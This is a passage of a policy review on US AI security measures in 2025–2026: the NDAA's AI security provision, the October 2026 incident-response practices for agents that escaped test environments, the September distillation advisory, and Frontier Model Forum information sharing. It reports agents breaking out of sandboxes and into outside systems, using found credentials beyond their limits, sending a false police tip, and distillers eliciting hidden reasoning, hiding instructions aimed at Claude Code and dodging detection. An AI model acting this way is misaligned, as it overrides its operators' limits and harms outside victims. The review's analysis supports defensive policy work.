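Neither bill appears to have passed under its own name. But on 18 December 2025 a shorter provision on the same subject became law, as section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It amends the previous year's intelligence act to task the NSA's AI center with developing guidance against technology theft by "nation-state adversaries". Its wording resembles the Senate bill's in places, such as where it covers sabotage and the supply chain, but the law mentions neither bill.

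| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and other well-resourced attackers | Foreign states and other well-resourced foreign attackers | States |
| Threats | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Mentions model weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government-run AI project | NSA must describe one | No | No |
| Consulting developers | Required | Required | Optional |
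| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | No separate requirement |
| Classified material | Optional annex | Optional annex, required briefing materials | Optional |

The enacted version gives the NSA much more freedom. The agency must identify vulnerabilities, the parts of the supply chain that would help a foreign state most, and ways to defend AI systems. It may work with willing companies and researchers, and may lend them computing resources for this work. The law sets no deadline. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*, which contains the committees' instructions on the act, sets deadlines of between 30 and 270 days for reports on subjects such as spaceports and border drones. It does not mention section 6601, although it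 also requires agencies to follow the directions in two earlier committee reports.

Under the law, the NSA "shall publish" the guidance, but its director decides which agencies, researchers and companies receive it, "at unclassified or classified levels". On a literal reading, the NSA could comply by giving a classified document to a few cleared recipients, though that would be a strange use of the word "publish". The two bills avoided this problem by requiring a public version. The provision places no duties on developers, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to the government.

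It is unclear whether the NSA has produced this guidance. The sheets it issued in 2026 on agents, MCP and cyber hygiene cover other subjects, and the September advisory on distillation covers only one way of copying a model. There could also be a classified document. The law sets no deadline and requires no report, so Congress would have to ask the agency directly to find out.

### How the October 2026 key practices came about

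On 16 October 2026, NIST announced the ten joint practices as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. That summer, several companies had reported that their models had escaped from test environments. These included the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had already told the government to add AI to its existing plans for handling incidents, a point Raunak and Cihon (2026) repeated in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in Maryland on 14 May.

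NIST held the workshop to find out how organisations respond to AI incidents and where existing guidance falls short. One session covered attacks on AI systems, and another covered malfunctions and misuse. Speakers came from Amazon Web Services, Google, the security company CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers. A Hugging Face employee sat on a panel about who is responsible when AI agents are involved, two months before agents attacked the company.

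More than 400 people took part. According to MeriTalk, they warned that an agent may fail faster than people can react. They also said that investigators need records of what an agent read and wrote, but that keeping those records conflicts with protecting the sensitive information in them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that an agent may have access to many connected services, so disconnecting one machine may not stop it. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because the same model can behave differently under similar conditions.

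NIST then sought comments on the practices from its industry consortium's Task Group 8, which deals with what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them. NIST set up the group for organisations that develop and test highly capable agents, so the reviewers were largely the people expected to follow the advice. That made impractical recommendations less likely, but it also gave developers more influence over the document than the organisations their agents might harm. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's center also runs secure tests of frontier models, which gave it experience of its own to draw on.

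### What the key practices cover

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA singled out unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The document is therefore much more specific to frontier AI developers than the NSA's sheets are, although the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

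The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event in which no such actions occurred but there was an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of them. For example, if a developer asks an agent to repair a faulty program on an isolated machine, and the agent finds a forgotten password and uses it to open the company's file store, that is a control incident. If the password had expired and the agent got no further, it would probably be a near-miss.

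The definition depends on why the agent acted as well as what it did. If the agent opened the file store because a hacker had hidden instructions in a document it was reading, the agencies would count the action as instructed. The event would then be an ordinary cyber attack in which someone used the agent as a tool. The definition therefore excludes cases where a foreign intelligence service tricks an agent into sending it model weights. A developer may not know for days whether anyone manipulated its agent, so it would be wise to investigate both possibilities from the start.

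The agencies advise developers to contain agents by giving them only the access they need, watching especially for ways they could copy model weights, and being ready to stop them. The agencies also want developers to preserve evidence by keeping the weights, intermediate versions of the model and detailed logs for as long as an investigation needs them. This complicates protection against theft, because developers have to guard the extra copies as carefully as the originals. National Law Review points out that keeping this much material may also conflict with a company's privacy obligations and its normal schedule for deleting records.

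NIST calls the document voluntary, and the agencies state that it is not legal or compliance guidance. A lawyer writing in National Law Review nevertheless expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. She belongs to a task force of NIST's consortium, so she may be inclined to think the document important. But her prediction is plausible, because a court deciding whether a developer was careless will look for a standard, and there are few others. According to The Vanguard USA, the news site CyberScoop called the document the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing the isolated environments in which companies test AI models.

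### Reporting incidents and near-misses

Three of the ten practices concern what a developer should tell others. It should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems the agent only passed through to reach its target, and give their security teams a timeline and a transcript of what the agent did. It should meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. It should then voluntarily tell NIST's and the NSA's centers about control incidents and near-misses, and explain why the agent acted as it did as well as which systems it entered. Where appropriate, it should also inform the public as early as feasible.

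The document is unusual among agency guidance because the agencies also use it to ask readers for information that would help them write better advice. Near-misses are especially valuable because a company can learn from them before anyone is harmed, and they may be more common than serious incidents. They are also easy to keep quiet about, since there is no victim to complain.

A presentation at the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished incident reporting from information sharing, which developers combine when they follow the practices. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about a specific event, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn. A developer may be more open when sharing information,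 where it also gets something back. The practices specify what companies should send the agencies, but how much the agencies will send back is not yet known.

Companies have reasons not to share near-miss reports, since each one admits that a safeguard failed and could be used in a lawsuit over a later incident. National Law Review notes that the agencies did not address legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. It suggests that companies run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That is sensible for a company, but lawyers are likely to delay the early publication that the agencies want. A Senate bill would make some reporting compulsory by requiring large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

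### Outside victims

The main criticism of the practices so far is that they do little to help the organisations that agents break into. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached outside parties, including Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. None of these victims was training or testing an agent, so the practices were not written for them.

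The article advises companies to keep logs for longer than 90 days, the point at which many delete them, because victims may not learn of an intrusion until much later. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia after the breach, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A victim that hears of an intrusion after 84 days would have less than a week to save its oldest records. The article also points out that the agencies advise developers to cancel only the stolen logins they control, which leaves victims to find and cancel the rest.

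Some of the criticism goes too far. The agencies did consider outside victims, since they tell developers to notify them and share evidence with them. The author also objects that the definition excludes agents that follow a hacker's hidden instructions, but existing guidance on cyber attacks already covers much of this. He also sells security services to the kind of company he says the government has neglected. Still, victims need instructions of their own, and telling developers to contact them does not provide those.

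NIST's plans could fill part of this gap. It intends to revise SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, to cover attacks on AI systems, and is considering a second part on misuse and malfunction, but it has not set a date for either. Participants in the May workshop also wanted contracts to state when an AI vendor must report an incident to its customers. This would help companies that buy agents, but Hugging Face and the Australian portal had not bought the agents that harmed them. An organisation in their position has to detect the intrusion itself or wait for the developer to report it.

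## The September 2026 US advisory on model distillation

The October practices deal with a developer's own agents. Five weeks earlier, on 8 September 2026, three US agencies published an advisory about outsiders who copy a developer's models by querying them. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this to American developers since at least late 2024. The advisory, numbered AA26-251A, is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may read it.

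### How distillation copies a model

To distil a model, a company writes many prompts about the skill it wants, such as repairing faulty code. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers.

At each position in a saved answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software calculates the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. The error is about 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and about 0.2 if it was 80%. The software then adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the error. After millions of answers, the student handles that kind of task much as the teacher does.

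Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one with little loss of performance. Developers routinely use it on their own models to make faster versions for customers. The forum uses "adversarial" to distinguish unauthorised distillation from the authorised kind, but the training works the same way in both.

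Distillation requires only the teacher model's answers, which the developer sells, so the copier never needs to open or move the weight files. Most of the measures in RAND's SL3 list therefore do little against distillation. The copier gets less than a thief who steals the weights, because the student model learns only the skills that the prompts covered. The copier also still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from. The developer can stop further copying by closing accounts, though it cannot recall the answers it has already sent.

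A model's reasoning is especially valuable to someone copying it, because it teaches the student model a method rather than just the answer to one question. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers usually hide the full version from customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how users the company linked to DeepSeek got around this by asking its model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step.

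The same users had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A company can use such grades in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favours the ones that score well. The student model then learns from the teacher model's judgements without imitating its text.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are also a security risk because they probably lose the teacher model's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company that collects answers about coding has no reason to collect refusals to help with weapons. But the company could add its own safeguards afterwards.

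### From company findings to government guidance

American developers made the accusation before the US government did. In February 2026, three of them disclosed large-scale extraction from their models, according to Just Security. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

On 23 February, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges (nearly four fifths) to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

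Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The three companies reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

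These claims are specific, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them. It also has an interest beyond its lost sales, because it supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. Independent confirmation would therefore be valuable.

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, addressed distillation in a memo on 23 April. He wrote that it lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Security Management reports that he promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices. The government would also look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable (Washington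 Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*).

The State Department then sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of the largest distillation attack it knew of. The same month, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newest models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

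The September advisory contains the best practices that Kratsios promised in April. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies refer to a White House memorandum on adversarial distillation, NSTM-4, which is probably the April memo under its formal name.

### What the agencies allege

The agencies say the six companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models. They list the models and skills each company targeted, which is unusually specific for a public document.

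| Company | Period | American models | Skills it allegedly copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Reasoning, legal tasks, writing, work as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18, from the same four families | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
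| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Coding, work as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development work, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale alone is weak evidence, because billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions a large model first trains on. But companies use distilled answers mainly in the later stages of training, where far less data has a large effect on how well a model reasons or writes code, so the claim may be true of those stages. The agencies do not show how much worse the Chinese models would be without the American answers, which they would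 have to do to establish the claim.

The advisory is more cautious about the Chinese government, saying only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In American intelligence assessments, "likely" usually means a probability of about 55 to 80%. The APT29 advisory had called it "almost certain" that the group belonged to Russian intelligence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns. CyberScoop went a little further, describing the practice as tacitly encouraged, but not directed, by political leaders in Beijing.

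### How much evidence the agencies show

The agencies do not explain how they know which answers from American models went into which Chinese model. They write most about DeepSeek, but the only source they cite for those claims is DeepSeek's own technical report, and only for a cost figure. As with the APT29 advisory, outsiders have to take the attribution on trust. The attribution matters more this time because Alibaba and the other five companies sell products abroad and could lose customers. Agencies usually name hacking groups instead, as they did two weeks earlier in FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

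Some of the advisory's most striking details were already public. SecureWorld reports that the agencies describe MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours and prompts that asked Claude to write out its reasoning. Anthropic had published both in February. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. These details should not be counted as a second, independent finding, because the agencies do not say whether they checked them against their own intelligence. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the 24-hour switch to Moonshot rather than MiniMax.

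Some entries in the advisory's lists of models are puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5, among other models, by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged two lists. They also accuse Moonshot of using gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI has published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without an account. And they mention that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write ordinary software, which may break Anthropic's rules but is not distillation. These problems don't undermine the main accusation, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists very carefully.

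The agencies also call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of data acquired through distillation, but they do not estimate that cost. The answers may have been cheap to buy. If each of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek produced 2,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost $4,500 in total. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other developers. The agencies probably use "true cost" to mean what American companies spent to build models that could give those answers. SecureWorld regards the passage as advocacy because the agencies use DeepSeek's own figure against it without doing their own accounting.

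### The methods and the signs of abuse

The agencies sort the companies' methods with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit, also maintains ATT&CK, the better-known equivalent for ordinary hacking. ATLAS groups methods by what the attacker is trying to do at each stage, from acquiring accounts and tools to taking data out. Security teams already use these categories to plan their defences, so they can apply an advisory that uses them without translating it into their own terms.

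One way to gain access to a model is to open many accounts with similar registration and payment details. Tricking the model into revealing its reasoning comes later. MiniMax also hid instructions in the text it sent to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

SecureWorld counts four methods that the agencies could not find in ATLAS. The companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among staff, which avoids regional bans and usage limits. They route requests to all the American models through one central system. They automatically strip identifying data from requests and choose the cheapest route for each one. Many legitimate businesses also compare prices and route requests centrally, so these two methods are suspicious only in combination with the others.

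Distillers rely on resellers that the agencies call "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that pass requests on to American models and hide where they came from. If a developer blocks one route, the distiller's system automatically switches to another.

A conventional advisory helps defenders find something that should not be on their network. *Threat Actors Deploy LummaC2 Malware to Exfiltrate Sensitive Data from Organizations*, from the FBI and CISA, gives indicators of compromise for a program that steals information. A file fingerprint rarely matches an innocent file, and any organisation can search for it. Distillation leaves no malicious file. Each request is valid, comes from a customer's account and may look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send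 variations of it tens of thousands of times.

The agencies therefore describe patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) and Paganini list the main ones, all of which can have innocent causes.

| Sign | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| An account is active day and night, with no idle periods | A factory uses the model to monitor its machines |
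| A new account reaches its maximum usage at once | A business has just switched from another provider |
| One account logs in from many addresses and devices | A small team shares a login to save money |
| Several accounts behave in step | A company runs the same task every hour for each department |
| A personal subscription handles as much traffic as a large business | A programmer has left several agents running |

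Only the developers, cloud companies and resellers that handle the requests can look for these signs, and each sees just part of the traffic. A distiller that spreads its requests over five providers may look like a moderately busy customer to each one.

The agencies recommend three immediate actions: detect abnormal prompts, accounts and behaviour; alter the answers that suspected distillers receive; and compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. For the third, they suggest that companies exchange network addresses, web domains, query volumes and timing patterns. Network addresses soon go out of date, so they are more useful in a fast exchange between companies than in a document that stays online for years.

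### What publication tells the distillers

A distiller can read the advisory and change its behaviour by adding pauses at night, increasing the use of new accounts gradually and not giving several accounts the same payment details. The agencies say the distillers' systems already respond automatically to being blocked, so distillers may adapt faster than APT29, which was still using WellMess a year after its exposure.

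The advice keeps some of its value even if distillers adapt. An account that pauses at night and grows slowly extracts fewer answers, so the distiller needs more accounts or more time to collect the same amount, and the teacher model may be out of date within months. Anthropic had also published several of the signs in February, including the example prompt, so the agencies revealed less than if they had been the first to disclose them. The signs, as Help Net Security lists them, don't include thresholds. A distiller learns that developers watch how quickly a new account reaches its limit, but not what speed they consider suspicious.

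The agencies revealed more by publishing the advice to alter answers secretly, because a distiller that reads it knows to test the answers it receives. The agencies say some distillers already did so, using "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A distiller could, for example, send the same questions, whose answers it knows, through several accounts and compare the results.

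### Altering answers without telling the user

Help Net Security describes several ways to make answers less useful for training. A developer can shorten the reasoning, vary the method used to reach the correct result, or vary the style. The last two make little difference to a person who only wants the answer, but a student model learns less from examples that do not follow a consistent method. Without notice, the developer can also send a suspected distiller's requests to a weaker model or change the answers given to confirmed distillers.

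Another option is differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to the model's outputs. More noise makes copying harder but also makes the answers less accurate, so the agencies advise combining differential privacy with usage limits and monitoring.

The agencies want the changes to be secret because a distiller that learns of a downgrade can discard the bad answers and open another account. One that does not notice may spend weeks training on those answers.

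The Next Web objects that the developer has only a suspicion, and that each mistake leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Wrong flags could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose a developer has a million accounts, 1,000 of them run by distillers, and its detection system catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so more than 90% of those receiving weaker answers would have done nothing wrong.

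Developers can do better than this by looking for groups of accounts that act together, as Anthropic does. But resellers mix distillation with other traffic, so even a correctly identified network may include students or small businesses who bought cheap access. These customers are not copying the developer's models, though they may have broken its terms.

Innocent users are probably also less likely than distillers to notice an undisclosed drop in quality. A company that trains models has the resources to test every account for one, but a small accounting firm is likely to assume that the model is not very good at its problem, and may act on a wrong answer that the stronger model would have got right.

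The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, and say developers should tell them about changes. These users can look much like distillers because they send many similar prompts, often about the model's most advanced abilities. If a developer gave them a weaker model without telling them, they might report that a dangerous ability was missing. However, the exception protects only researchers the developer has already identified. SecureWorld also points out that it is hard to tell a distiller from a large business or a benchmarking project, and that automatic systems can both miss distillers and flag legitimate users.

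In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". This aim is stricter than the agencies' advice. A developer could come closer to it by asking a suspicious account to verify its identity before changing the answers it receives, since the agencies already recommend stronger identity checks. This would warn some distillers, but also give ordinary customers a chance to show that they are legitimate. Changing the style and reasoning of an answer while keeping it correct does less harm than switching to a weaker model, and would be a better first step when there is little evidence of distillation.

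### Readers outside the AI industry

The advisory quickly reached people who do not train models. Manufacturing Business Technology reported it to manufacturers in *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. WaterISAC told water utilities that the agencies "allege" the campaigns, making clear to its members that the claim was the agencies' own.

WaterISAC's analyst mentioned that utilities increasingly use AI to analyse logs and spot abnormal readings, but did not mention that a utility could be mistaken for a distiller. A system that checks pump readings every minute runs day and night without idle periods, which is one of the agencies' signs of distillation. Paganini warns businesses more directly that shared accounts and heavy use by many developers may trigger false alarms. A utility could reduce the risk by giving each system its own account and telling the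 vendor in advance how much use to expect.

### Denials, legality and likely effect

China denied the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang rejected the new claims and accused the agencies of deliberately attacking Chinese progress in AI, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. None of the six companies replied to requests for comment. The embassy's answers are so general that they do little to rebut Anthropic's account of particular staff and dates. But the agencies published few specifics that a company could refute.

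Distillation is less clearly illegal than the word "theft" suggests. The agencies write that the companies violated American developers' terms of use, which is a breach of contract. They also accept that distillation itself is a legitimate research technique. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", according to KEYT, which implies that some may not. CyberScoop adds that American developers themselves face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies who say the developers trained on copyrighted work without permission. The cases differ because using fraudulent accounts is deceptive, whether or not training on the answers is legal. Still, a developer that defends its own use of other people's writing will find it awkward to argue that nobody may train on its model's output.

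Uren's title shows that he is pessimistic about the likely effect. He wrote in July, before the advisory, but the agencies' description of the resellers supports his pessimism. A developer that closes one account faces thousands more, and the distiller can also turn to other providers. Cooperation between providers would make this harder, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not specify who should organise it or what legal protection participants would have. Without an organiser or legal protection, competing companies may hesitate to exchange customer data.

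The advisory could still slow distillation and make it more expensive, but Chinese developers are unlikely to stop while American models remain ahead and on sale to the public. A developer can fully prevent distillation of a model only by withholding it from customers, and would then lose the income that funds the next one.

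## Information sharing among frontier AI developers

Six competing American companies have a private channel for exchanging information about attacks on their models. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On 28 March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). It had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

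The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and members can share who the attackers are, how they work and what traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or hack into a power grid.

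The second category matters most to a developer worried about espionage, because one member's indicators can help another find the same intruder. The third can also affect security, because a developer that learns what a rival's model can do may realise that its own next model will need better protection.

The Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. It argues that a vague mandate produces too many reports that nobody can use, while the people who need a particular warning may never get it. With three defined categories, the Forum can bring together the teams at each company that work on those problems.

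### How a report reaches the other members

The Forum has not published how one member's report reaches the others. Its 2025 announcement describes an earlier trial in which it helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks published by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. If other firms are notified before publication, they can fix the weakness before attackers read about it.

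It is unclear whether members now send reports to the Forum's staff or directly to each other, and whether a sender can choose the recipients or stay anonymous. Staying anonymous would be hard among six companies, because a detailed report on a model's safeguards would often reveal whose model it was.

Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats, looking for weaknesses in their own systems, testing models, preparing for incidents and improving safety training. A Traffic Light Protocol label controls who may see a document, whereas the Forum's agreement also controls how recipients use it. If one member reports a jailbreak that works on its model, a second member may test its own model against the jailbreak and train it to resist, but the second member's sales staff may not use the report to persuade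 a customer to switch.

The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell what happens to a member that breaks these rules. A contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, made this point and said it was unclear whether anyone would enforce the agreement. The contributor thought private channels could still be valuable, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers tell other laboratories things they would never be allowed to publish.

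### What governments and the public receive

The Forum does not describe any working route from this channel to governments. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* said in February 2026 that the Forum would set up further channels with governments and others "as needed", and in May the Forum was still exploring the idea. Meanwhile, companies talk to governments separately. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that many developers have voluntary arrangements with the US government, including with NIST's center (Meserole (2026), *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). An agency could therefore hear about an attack from one company without learning that others had seen it too.

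The public gets general advice, such as the Forum's paper on adversarial distillation. Members have also used shared information to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. The Forum planned to say more about the guidance and datasets later in 2026, but it considers some of its tools too sensitive to release.

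### What members have shared

The Forum reported in February that members had exchanged information in the categories covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it said these exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but it did not describe any of them.

The press has reported one specific use of the Forum. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. According to the version of the report in The Star, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had said in February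 that other firms' reports helped it identify some distillers, but those reports may have come directly from the firms rather than through the Forum.

The Forum doesn't publish how many reports members send, how fast they arrive or how often recipients act on them, so outsiders can't tell whether all six members contribute or one company supplies nearly everything. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition gave researchers access, and they found that a few members did most of the sharing. The Forum could publish the number of reports in each category and the typical delay without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

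### Obstacles between competitors

#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging prices, customer lists or product plans can be evidence of such an agreement. A company takes little legal risk if it tells a rival that a network address is sending suspicious requests and each then decides for itself what to do. But if the two agree to refuse the same customer, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott.

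The companies present distillation as a danger to national security, but they also fear that cheap imitations will take their customers. According to The Star, US officials estimate that it costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, but the estimate comes from one anonymous source. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's report, mentions that the companies are uncertain about antitrust law.

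The Forum deals with this through its narrow categories and permitted uses, and says its legal arrangements ensure that members comply with antitrust law. Its members still want the government to confirm what is allowed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on safety coordination within the industry. In his June testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has also urged the antitrust agencies to clarify the rules on joint safety testing and some kinds of information sharing.

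Clearer rules would help, but a broad exemption for anything the companies call "safety" would be risky because people who meet regularly to discuss attacks could also discuss prices or release dates. Written guidance with examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges would let security teams act quickly while keeping commercial subjects off limits.

#### Export controls, trade secrets and commercial use

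Export controls can apply even when information stays inside the United States, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national may legally count as exporting it. These rules could cover a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon, and frontier AI developers employ researchers from many countries. The Forum has asked for guidance but does not say how members handle such cases now.

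The agreement does not require members to exchange algorithmic insights, which protects most of their trade secrets. However, a report on a dangerous capability may reveal what an unreleased model can do, and one on a jailbreak may reveal how a safeguard works. The limits on use are meant to stop a rival from profiting from either. They are easier to apply to sales pitches than to what engineers remember, because someone who learns that a competitor's method has failed may avoid it in the next project without mentioning the report.

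#### Privacy and disclosure

The Forum's public documents discuss intellectual property and antitrust but not customer privacy. Information about distillers is bound to include data about innocent people who use the same resellers. Members could reduce the privacy risk by sharing network addresses and timing patterns but not prompts. A 2015 US law protects companies that share some kinds of cyber threat data, but it was written before this type of copying existed.

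Companies also worry about what happens to information they give the government. Meserole wants agencies to explain when they might have to disclose it to the public. The Forum adds that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report an incident. This is probably true, but such duties would bind the Forum's own members, so they have their own reasons to want the duties narrow.

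### Who is left out

Of the developers whose models the September advisory lists, only xAI, which makes Grok, is not on the Forum's membership list. xAI may therefore not receive any warnings that members exchange about a distiller, and the members may not learn what xAI has seen. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, so they can contribute evidence about distillation even when nobody is copying their own models.

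The Forum named six members in May and June 2026. An August copy of its home page shows only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the list may be incomplete, so it is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta have left.

In February the Forum planned a trial of information sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this expansion. Universities and smaller laboratories would therefore have to wait, although the Forum also wants to distribute safety tools more widely. These institutions have less to steal than the largest developers but fewer people to discover an attack on their own.

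Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download, so theft of those weights is not a concern. But a jailbreak that works on a Forum member's model may also work on theirs, and they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so they would benefit most from a warning before release. Some members also publish weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b, so the Forum has some experience of this problem.

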